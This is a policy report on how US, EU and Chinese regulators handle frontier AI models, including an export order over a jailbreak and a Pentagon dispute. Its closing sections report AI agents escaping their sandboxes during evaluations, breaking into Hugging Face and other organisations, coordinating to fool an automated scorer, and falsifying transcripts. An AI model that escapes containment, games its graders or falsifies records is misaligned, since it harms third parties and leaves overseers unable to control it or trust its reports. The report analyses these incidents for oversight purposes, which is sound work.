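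Four House members, two from each party, asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether Commerce had followed the act's interagency and public-notice process before treating the models as an emerging technology. The act allows interim controls by notice to a single company, which helps the government's case, but it allows them for technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process. Kessler's testimony suggests that no such process took place for these models.

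The government's best answer is that Congress wrote the act broadly because new technologies appear faster than regulations, and that judges rarely second-guess the executive on military risks. Because the act limits judicial review, a challenger would probably have to show that Commerce had clearly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. On the public record, the claim that remote access is an export looks like the weakest part of the government's case.

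A court may never decide whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it, but Lutnick has since withdrawn the order, which probably makes the case moot. Anthropic itself complied and negotiated. A company losing sales every day has little reason to wait for a judge, so the government has a lot of power even where its legal position is doubtful.

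### Whether the response was proportionate

The case for acting quickly is better than Anthropic's statement suggests. Officials had just learned of one way past the safeguards and couldn't be sure how much it would let users do. Those safeguards restricted a model that Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic had also conceded that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behavior. Officials could reverse a shutdown later, but they couldn't undo a successful attack on a power grid.

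But the order went much further than the problem required. Commerce could have shown Anthropic the report and given it a few days to block the technique, which is roughly what the new classifier later did. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026. If the shutdown cut that by just 5 percent, Anthropic lost about $81 million over the 18 days, more than 200 times the basic civil fine for an export violation.

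After the dispute, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for judging jailbreaks. It scores how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score low on added capability if other models really could do the same things. Anthropic had just lost its product for 18 days, so it isn't a neutral author of the scale. But the officials' decision would have been more defensible if they had answered those four questions before sending the letter.

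### The order beside section 3(c)

Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before Lutnick's letter. Section 3(c) of the order disclaims licensing power, but the two documents don't formally conflict because the disclaimer doesn't cover export law. Lutnick also required a license for access by foreigners, not for release itself.

If the developer of a public model can't tell foreigners from Americans, it needs the government's permission to serve anyone. The letter therefore had the effect of a release permit, imposed after the release. At the July hearing, Kessler came close to saying that the export power backs up the voluntary scheme. He said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the route in the executive order.

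Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable 5 before launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release. This early cooperation didn't protect it, which weakens the incentive Kessler described. Other developers still seem to have concluded that it is safer to ask first. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman said this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal" (quoted in Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

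### The AI Diffusion Rule

The government had once planned to control exports of AI models through a published rule. The AI Diffusion Rule, which Biden's Commerce Department issued in January 2025, mainly limited exports of advanced chips, but it also controlled exports of the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries could move such weights to most of the world, while other recipients generally needed a license, which BIS would deny by default. Published weights were exempt, as were the weights of closed models less powerful than the best open model.

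The rule was meant to stop a foreign government or company from obtaining a frontier model to run on its own machines. This is sensible, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards, and nobody can take the model back. But the rule would have done nothing about the Amazon jailbreak, because Fable 5's users queried the model on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled and never received the weights.

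The Diffusion Rule had the usual weaknesses of a compute threshold, but developers could have read it, worked out whether their models crossed the threshold, and used the 120 days before compliance began to prepare. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 and did not replace it with another general control on model weights. So when officials became alarmed about a particular model a year later, they had no published rule to apply and instead used a letter that went further than the Diffusion Rule had.

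Export control can slow the spread of closed weights as long as developers keep them secure. It has little effect once someone steals the weights or a developer anywhere publishes a comparable model. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced the findings in the Amazon report, comes from a Chinese company outside the jurisdiction of American licensing.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

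The government can also use its power as a customer to punish a developer, and Anthropic is again the main example. It had a $200 million Pentagon contract but refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the right to use them for all lawful purposes. After talks failed, Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

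Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a separate court, with opposite results. One law concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". On August 27 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, held that a supplier openly enforcing the terms of its contract didn't fit that description. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, and permanently blocked the designation made under that law.

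The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motive was irrelevant. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defense system built on Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to let the Pentagon label an American company a security threat for openly building limits into its product.

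Henderson's argument is more persuasive. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading almost any of them could qualify as a supply-chain risk whenever a refusal inconvenienced the Pentagon. That reading also works against the rest of the government's policy. Commerce took Fable 5 offline because its refusals were too easy to bypass, while the Pentagon treated Claude's refusals as the danger.

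As of early December 2026, the second designation remains in force. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse thinks this one probably will, because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also sees a better chance than usual, given the dissent and the conflicting ruling in California (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

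Anthropic warned investors that it could lose revenue and customers over both disputes, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Any damage is hard to see so far in its total revenue, which in the third quarter was about twice the quarterly average for the first half of the year. Losing government work is a weak punishment for a company whose private business is growing that fast, though it would hurt a smaller developer that depended on defense contracts.

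### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On September 30, 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The commission has announced no charges.

An FTC inquiry can force companies to hand over documents and answer questions under oath, which would give the government information about their safety practices that no AI-specific rule now provides. But the commission usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It typically negotiates an order in which the company promises to change its conduct, often with outside assessments for 20 years. If the company violates the order, the commission can seek penalties of up to about $53,000 for each violation, or for each day a violation continues.

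Those penalties can become very large. Facebook agreed to an FTC order in 2012 over its privacy promises, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the order. That was about 9 percent of its revenue for the previous year, far more than any fixed fine in the table above would cost a frontier developer. But reaching that settlement took seven years and two investigations. If the current inquiry produced an order with specific safety commitments, the FTC would have much more power over developers the next time something went wrong.

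### Staff, money and expertise

BIS needs only a few lawyers to write a letter, but it needs far more people to supervise an industry. In the mid-2020s the bureau had roughly 500 to 600 employees and a budget of $191 million a year to control exports ranging from machine tools to missile parts. In 2025 it had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, a region where smugglers were moving AI chips. It has asked Congress to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, which is still less than Anthropic earns in two days.

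The June order could have overwhelmed the licensing staff if Anthropic had applied for licenses to comply. BIS handles around 40,000 applications in a typical year. By September Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 a year, and many of them presumably employ foreigners. One application for each of these customers would have added about 30 percent to the bureau's annual workload, not counting smaller businesses and individual users.

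A lack of technical knowledge limits enforcement even more. Kessler's answer to the House committee implied that BIS depends on CAISI to judge what a model can do. CAISI is itself small and has no permanent director. Standard federal salaries are capped below $200,000, a fraction of what frontier developers pay experienced researchers. The government can get expertise from the NSA or from the companies, as it did when Anthropic's engineers worked with officials on the new classifier. Relying on a company is reasonable for fixing a known flaw, but it makes it harder for officials to challenge a developer that says a flaw is harmless.

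More enforcement money wouldn't necessarily produce clearer rules. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that BIS increasingly makes policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". A published standard for when a jailbreak justifies a license order would cost very little, and BIS could apply it with its current staff, though Kessler may be right about regulation in general.

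## How the European Union and China do it

Unlike the United States, the European Union and China have binding rules written for general-purpose AI. In both, an executive body can penalize companies that ignore the rules. In the EU it is the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, and in China it is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online speech.

### What a large model's provider owes the EU

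The AI Act's duties fall on the "provider", the company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever that company is based. Heavier duties apply once the model's training compute, counted by the Commission's method, passes 10²⁵ FLOP.

Under Article 52 of the act, the provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers have to estimate their compute before the main run, so the two weeks usually start during planning. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization reaches the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in about three days, so if the two weeks started only at the crossing, a run several times larger could finish before the notice was due.

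The provider can argue in its notice that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It might show, for example, that the model does badly on every test of dangerous capabilities. The provider bears the burden of proof, and if it doesn't persuade the Commission, the model stays classified as posing systemic risk. If the Commission designated a model on other grounds, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give new reasons.

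Article 55 imposes four continuing duties, described in activeMind.legal's *Article 55* and Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). The act states these duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice gives the details for companies that sign it.

| Duty | What the act requires | What the Code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Testing the model, including adversarial testing | Tests for weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, usually with outside evaluators |
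| Risk mitigation | Assessing and reducing systemic risks from development, release and use | Deciding beforehand how much risk is acceptable, and not going ahead above that level |
| Incidents | Reporting serious incidents and possible fixes "without undue delay" | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Cybersecurity | Protecting the model and its physical infrastructure | Security strong enough to stop insiders and non-state attackers |

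The Code's shortest reporting deadline is for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Signatories have to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days and a death within ten. They also send the office a report on each model's risks around the time they release the model.

### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can demonstrate compliance by following the Code, and the Commission says it will focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to it. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show that they meet them some other way. Unlike the Accord, the Code is backed by a statute.

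The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 at the start. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta declined to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

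Each signatory to the Code decides what level of risk it will accept. The AI Office can challenge a company's reasoning, but it has no fixed number to compare with a model's test results.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties for large models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, examine and restrict models, and fine their providers.

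A formal request for information must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. If the answers aren't sufficient to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the act's panel of scientists, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*.

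Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand that evaluators get the model's weights, the infrastructure it runs on and every level of access the provider gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the provider turn off logging of what the evaluators do, which keeps the provider from learning the test questions. By contrast, METR has employee-level access at Anthropic only because Anthropic agreed to it.

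The Commission can appoint outside experts for this work. When it judges their independence, it must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Accenture, which has a joint business group with Anthropic, would have trouble passing that check.

Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores a request can be fined. Before making a request, the Commission can talk with the provider and make any promises the provider offers legally binding.

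The implementing regulation adds an emergency power that lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission can use it if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the act. This power may be the easiest part of the system to challenge in court, because the Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, and neither obviously authorizes a new kind of order.

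Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be $990 million, or between five and six days' revenue at its third-quarter pace.

To fine a provider, the Commission has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It also has to send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

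### What the Commission has done with them

On August 24, 2026, the AI Office sent its first requests, each titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Despite the title, Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request about a general-purpose model. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received a request.

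Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, later said that the Commission had sent questions about safety to about ten developers of the most advanced models, and questions about copyright and training data to about 20 companies. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work.

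On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that developers should "get their house in order" and that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as quoted in KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins by their agents and whether any organization in the EU was affected. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or possibly January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of early December 2026, the Commission has announced no fine and no restriction on any model.

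The case could be hard to win. The act exempts research, and the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 partly supports that argument, because it requires providers to assess risks from a model's development. A provider could answer that the duty doesn't apply to a model it never offered in Europe.

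### China's assessment and filing system

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public there.

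Article 17 applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity". The provider has to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, officials treat almost any public chatbot as covered, and they have turned the filing into something close to a license:

1. The provider tests its training data and its model, or hires someone to do so, and writes an assessment report.
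2. It sends the report to the CAC's provincial office with its user agreement, its rules for data labelers, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Provincial officials review the file and try out the model themselves, then pass the case to the national office.
4. If the CAC accepts the filing, it publishes the service's name and gives it a number, which the provider has to display.

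A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model usually needs only a simpler registration with the local office.

The CAC had accepted 302 filings by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. The EU's heavier duties, by comparison, might apply to several dozen models worldwide.

China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document in February 2024 that sets out what providers have to test. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 version, reviewers check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. The provider also needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When the model is tested on a sample of 1,000 of them, at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable.

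The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set of harmless ones. The harmless set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse every political question.

The document lists 31 risks. Eight concern "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion of state power or damaging the country's image, and nine are forms of discrimination. The rest include infringing copyright, leaking personal information and giving unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. None is about whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a network. The document also has a general instruction for providers to watch for models that deceive people or copy themselves, and for misuse in making malware or biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no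 test or pass mark.

The tests are therefore overwhelmingly about content. Even with different questions, they would screen poorly for dangerous capabilities, because a 90 percent pass rate allows one bad answer in ten. That may be tolerable for misleading advertising, but someone who wanted help with a weapon could ask ten times. The same standards committee discusses weapons and loss of control at greater length in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which isn't binding.

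China already has the procedures that a stricter system would need. Companies submit their models before launch, and officials test them. Adding a serious test for biological or cyber capabilities would require revising a standard and finding people who could run the test, but not a new legal power.

### Compared with the United States

| | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
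| Legal durability | A law that only the EU's legislature can repeal | Agency rules that the agencies can rewrite | Orders and agreements that a president can drop |
| Coverage | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP offered in the EU, including open-weight ones | Generative services offered to the mainland public | Developers that volunteer, and any company Commerce singles out |
| What the public learns | Summaries of training content; a list of systemic-risk models | Names of filed services, but not their results | Very little about federal tests |
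| Power to stop a release | Market restriction, withdrawal, recall and emergency orders | No launch without a filing | A license order under export law |

The EU's law can be changed, but less easily than a US executive order. Rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, were due in August 2026. An amending package proposed in November 2025 postponed most of them to December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The package did not change the powers over general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Changing the law took about eight months and a vote in the European Parliament, whereas Trump revoked Biden's order himself on his first day in office.

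Models on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2027 to comply with the EU's rules, according to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), though few of them are still at the frontier. The EU also covers open-weight models, which the American framework leaves out, but a recall would do little once people have downloaded the weights. China's rules regulate services, so they don't clearly cover a developer that only publishes its weights.

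The public learns less from the EU system than the act suggests. The Commission hasn't published its requests for information and, according to KIberblick, wouldn't say which versions of the models were available in Europe. Still, the law requires European providers' training summaries to be public, while American officials won't release the framework they use for testing.

The American executive branch has acted fastest in an emergency. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic roughly 90 minutes, whereas the European Commission would first need evidence of an apparent infringement. Requiring evidence is worth the extra time in most cases, because the company can contest it and a court can review it. China needs no emergency order for a new service, and its authorities can block foreign services that don't comply.

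### Cost, delay and weak enforcement

Compliance costs are a bigger problem for small developers than for the leading ones. At the price Heim and Koessler used for rented chips, 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million. If evaluations, security and paperwork cost another $2 million, they would add almost 30 percent to the cost of that run, but only 1 percent to the cost of a $200 million run. The best counterargument is that the Commission can raise the threshold and a provider can contest its model's status, but neither helps a startup much if it has to hire lawyers first.

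China's rules have delayed releases. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but opened it to the public only at the end of August, after the new rules had taken effect and officials had cleared it. The AI Act doesn't require approval before release, so any delay in Europe comes from preparing documents or from caution. Meta withheld some Llama models from the EU in 2024, but it blamed uncertainty about data protection law. The AI Act has not so far taken a frontier model away from European customers, though an American order did when it led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 for everyone.

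Critics also doubt that the AI Office has enough people. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who put its staff at 145, with 34 in the compliance team and 38 in the safety team. The safety team has about four people for each developer that received safety questions in August. The Commission has proposed 38 more positions, which depend on the 2027 budget. A report by the policy group Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

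Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants early and active enforcement, thinks the office should concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models. That seems right, and it makes the staffing look more adequate. The office can also hire outside experts, and providers must give it access that CAISI gets only by agreement.

The EU's record with its other technology laws gives the critics more reason to worry. Under the Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, the Commission has made 20 preliminary findings of a violation since 2023 but fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Officials reply that their decisions have to survive in court and that they would rather get a company to change than fine it. For example, the Commission closed one case against Meta after the company promised to make illegal content easier to report. This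 defense is fair for platform rules, since slow improvement is still useful there, but it is weaker for frontier models because a developer may have replaced the model several times before the case ends.

Enforcement also creates political conflict with the United States. When the Commission said it would fine Google €890 million under its competition rules for digital markets, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Both companies now facing possible proceedings under the AI Act are also American.

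## Judging whether the rules work

Whether an AI rule made anyone safer depends on what developers did, but officials usually account for a rule by listing their own actions, such as signing the order, meeting the deadline and sending the requests. Five questions cover most of what developers did. Their order matters because a rule that fails an early question can't do well on the later ones.

1. Did the rule reach the right actors? Start from the harm, list the companies whose models could cause it, and count how many had a duty at the time. A proposed rule scores zero, however good the draft.
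2. Did the government learn anything it lacked? Compare what companies told officials with what they had already published, and note when officials received it.
3. Did a developer act differently? Look for a dated change, such as a delayed release or a stopped training run, and then for other reasons the company might have had to make it.
4. What did it cost? Staff hours are the easy part. Delayed products, leaked secrets and tests that companies stop running for fear of the results are harder to count and may matter more.
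5. Did it last? Check whether the duty, the staff and the data outlived the president who started it.

The license order of June 2026, for example, does well on the third question because it changed what Anthropic did, but badly on the last two because it was costly and left no published standard.

Judging the rules after an incident also requires recording four dates: when the first warning appeared inside the company, when the harm began, when the company understood what had happened, and when the government found out. A rule could have prevented the harm only if it would have led someone to act between the first warning and the start of the harm.

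### The record of Executive Order 14110

Biden's order looks successful judged by completed tasks, but the 13 requirements audited in 2024 did not concern frontier developers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies had fully carried out all 13. "Rarely for GAO, we had no recommendations," Kevin Walsh, one of its directors, said in MeriTalk. GAO had picked requirements with clear expectations and deadlines by the end of March 2024, and all of them concerned how agencies manage AI and recruit people to work on it.

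A wider count, in Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, is less favorable. It divides the order into 150 requirements. After 90 days, the White House claimed to have completed 21 that were due, and the Stanford researchers could confirm 11 of them from public evidence. After 180 days, they could confirm 49 of 69. The unconfirmed tasks may still have been finished, since some involved secret work, such as assessing weak points in the power grid. The researchers also thought the White House had reported its progress much better than earlier administrations had on their AI orders.

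The line-by-line tracker is more useful than the totals. The White House listed the reporting duty for developers as implemented in January 2024. Stanford HAI marked it "in progress" because the Commerce Department hadn't said which companies had to report, and because officials had to keep collecting and evaluating information. By contrast, the tracker marks the rules for cloud providers as implemented, one of them about three months early. The order had only told Commerce to propose those rules, so proposing them completed the task, even though no provider ever had to comply.

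The researchers last updated the tracker's statuses in June 2024, so it doesn't cover the order's final seven months. The table updates the main items.

| Task | By January 2025 | Since the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Regular reports from developers and cluster owners | One compulsory survey and a proposed rule | No final rule |
| Checks on foreign cloud customers | A proposed rule | No final rule, though Trump's 2021 order still supports part of it |
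| Government testing of models | A new institute with two testing agreements | The institute continues under a new name, with more agreements |
| AI officers in federal agencies | In place at the main agencies | New White House budget office memoranda kept the post |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | A framework for suppliers | Trump ordered its revision or replacement in May 2025 |

On the first question, the order did poorly. Its survey reached some frontier developers, but its regular reporting duty never bound anyone. On the second, the best public evidence comes from the testing institute, which worked with its British counterpart to test one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model and published the results in late 2024. Nobody outside government knows what the survey added. No developer is publicly known to have delayed or changed a model because of the reporting duty. The duty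 also imposed little burden, because it never took effect.

The measures that lasted were the ones the next administration also wanted. Trump's officials wanted a body that tests models and an AI officer in each agency, so they kept both and rewrote the terms. The reporting rule had a better statutory basis than either, but it had no staff, contracts or established practices when the order ended. An administration that wants a duty to survive would do better to finish the rule before setting up committees.

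### What happened at Hugging Face, and who knew

The events of July 2026 are the best test of these rules, because OpenAI and outside investigators published so much about them. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on several models with some of their safeguards switched off. Agents built on those models got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers, played a smaller part.

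In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve, which the test's designers hadn't intended.

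The table gives the sequence, mostly from the technical report by OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training get internet access that OpenAI had tried to deny them | An internal team notices some of this around the same time |
| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff, who advise that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service | OpenAI's security team, which makes repairs; testing resumes on July 7 |
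| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion itself |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public and law enforcement, but not who was responsible |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | Everyone |

The government first heard about the intrusion from the victim, Hugging Face. The company said on July 16 that it had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* adds that the FBI heard before OpenAI knew its agent had done it. For several days, then, investigators had a report of a serious attack by an unknown party, while OpenAI was contacting Hugging Face as a worried customer.

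The first unauthorized internet access came 46 days before the attack, and the June alert came 14 days before it. That is plenty of time for a rule to work if it makes somebody pay attention to the right thing.

### Testing each instrument against the cases

Anthropic disclosed its own breaches on July 30. Anadolu Agency reported that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. The next table assumes that BIS's 2024 reporting proposal and the cloud rule had both been in force.

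| Instrument | Attack on Hugging Face | Anthropic's three breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | May have covered the main model, whose training compute OpenAI hasn't published | May have covered the models, but has no bearing on how Anthropic set up a test |
| Training report | One notice of plans due April 15 and the next on July 15, two days after the attack ended | Notices on the same dates, with no duty to mention an accident |
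| Pre-release testing | Missed the main model, which OpenAI never meant to release | Missed the internal model, and would not have examined Anthropic's test setup |
| Customer check | Didn't apply, since OpenAI wasn't a foreign cloud customer | Didn't apply, since Anthropic wasn't one either |
| California's incident duty | Didn't apply, according to a state official | Not triggered |
| A duty to report near-misses within 15 days | Report due June 10, if the clock started on May 26 | Useful only if Anthropic had noticed sooner |

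Under the proposal, officials at BIS might have learned in April, from a training report, of the runs OpenAI began in May and June, and they could have asked how it kept its agents isolated. But OpenAI had tested its isolated environment and believed it was secure. It hadn't yet found the weaknesses, so an honest answer would have reassured the officials.

Even complete records can contain false information. Wijk and colleagues found that AI agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts examined, wrongly believing that the scorer would read them. An official relying on a developer's logs would need a way to check that they are accurate.

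Pre-release testing missed the attack for the more basic reason that it applies to models about to be released, and these events happened during training, testing and internal use. The government had worked with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack, it also cited British tests showing that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could increasingly sustain long cyber operations. Evaluators had therefore measured the ability, but they hadn't examined the setting where OpenAI would run the model with fewer safeguards and thousands of copies in parallel.

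OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT, and the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. A test of the public product could therefore reveal very little wrong with a model that is dangerous inside the company that built it.

A customer check would have failed even at the outside services the agents passed through, because the agents used other people's accounts. A provider that had verified every customer would have identified the account's owner, who knew nothing about the attack.

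### Why the incident laws didn't apply

California's law gives a large developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's emergency services office. A deputy director of that office confirmed at a hearing on August 10 that the attack fell below the state's threshold, according to Mission Local. The breakouts at Anthropic and Meta didn't trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

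Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident in the same four ways. Three of these definitions require actual harm, meaning bodily injury or worse. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the exception for tests covers OpenAI's evaluation. Arnold and Llerena think it arguably doesn't, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They think the catastrophe requirement is the harder obstacle to mandatory reporting, and they object that a company often can't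 tell whether an event meets such conditions until someone has investigated it.

Even if the law had applied, it would have added little. Its fifteen-day reporting deadline, counted from July 20, would have fallen on August 4, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the matter publicly. The report needs little more than a date and a short description.

A duty to report near-misses is the only reporting rule that could have produced a warning in time. Agents reaching the internet against their developer's wishes would probably count as a control incident, or at least a near-miss, under the voluntary federal guidance of October 2026. A report by June 10 would have reached officials a month before the attack. They might not have acted on it. OpenAI's own responders saw much clearer evidence on June 27 and let the run continue, and no American agency had better information or clear authority to stop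 it. The duty might have had more effect within OpenAI, by forcing the team that noticed the problem in May to explain it to someone senior enough to sign the report.

A definition based on agents exceeding their instructions could also miss incidents like Anthropic's breaches. If engineers misconfigure a test so that it targets a real company, a model that attacks the company may be doing exactly what they asked, but the company is harmed just as much.

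The access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, came to light in September and raises the question of which government should be told about such an incident. The other instruments wouldn't have helped, because they cover a developer's training, releases and customers, not the systems its agents get into. An incident report would have gone to California, not Australia. California may pass its reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but not to foreign governments, according to the text printed by CounselStack. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to share such information with other countries under confidentiality agreements, a provision that would be easy to copy.

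### Self-correction or a case for binding rules

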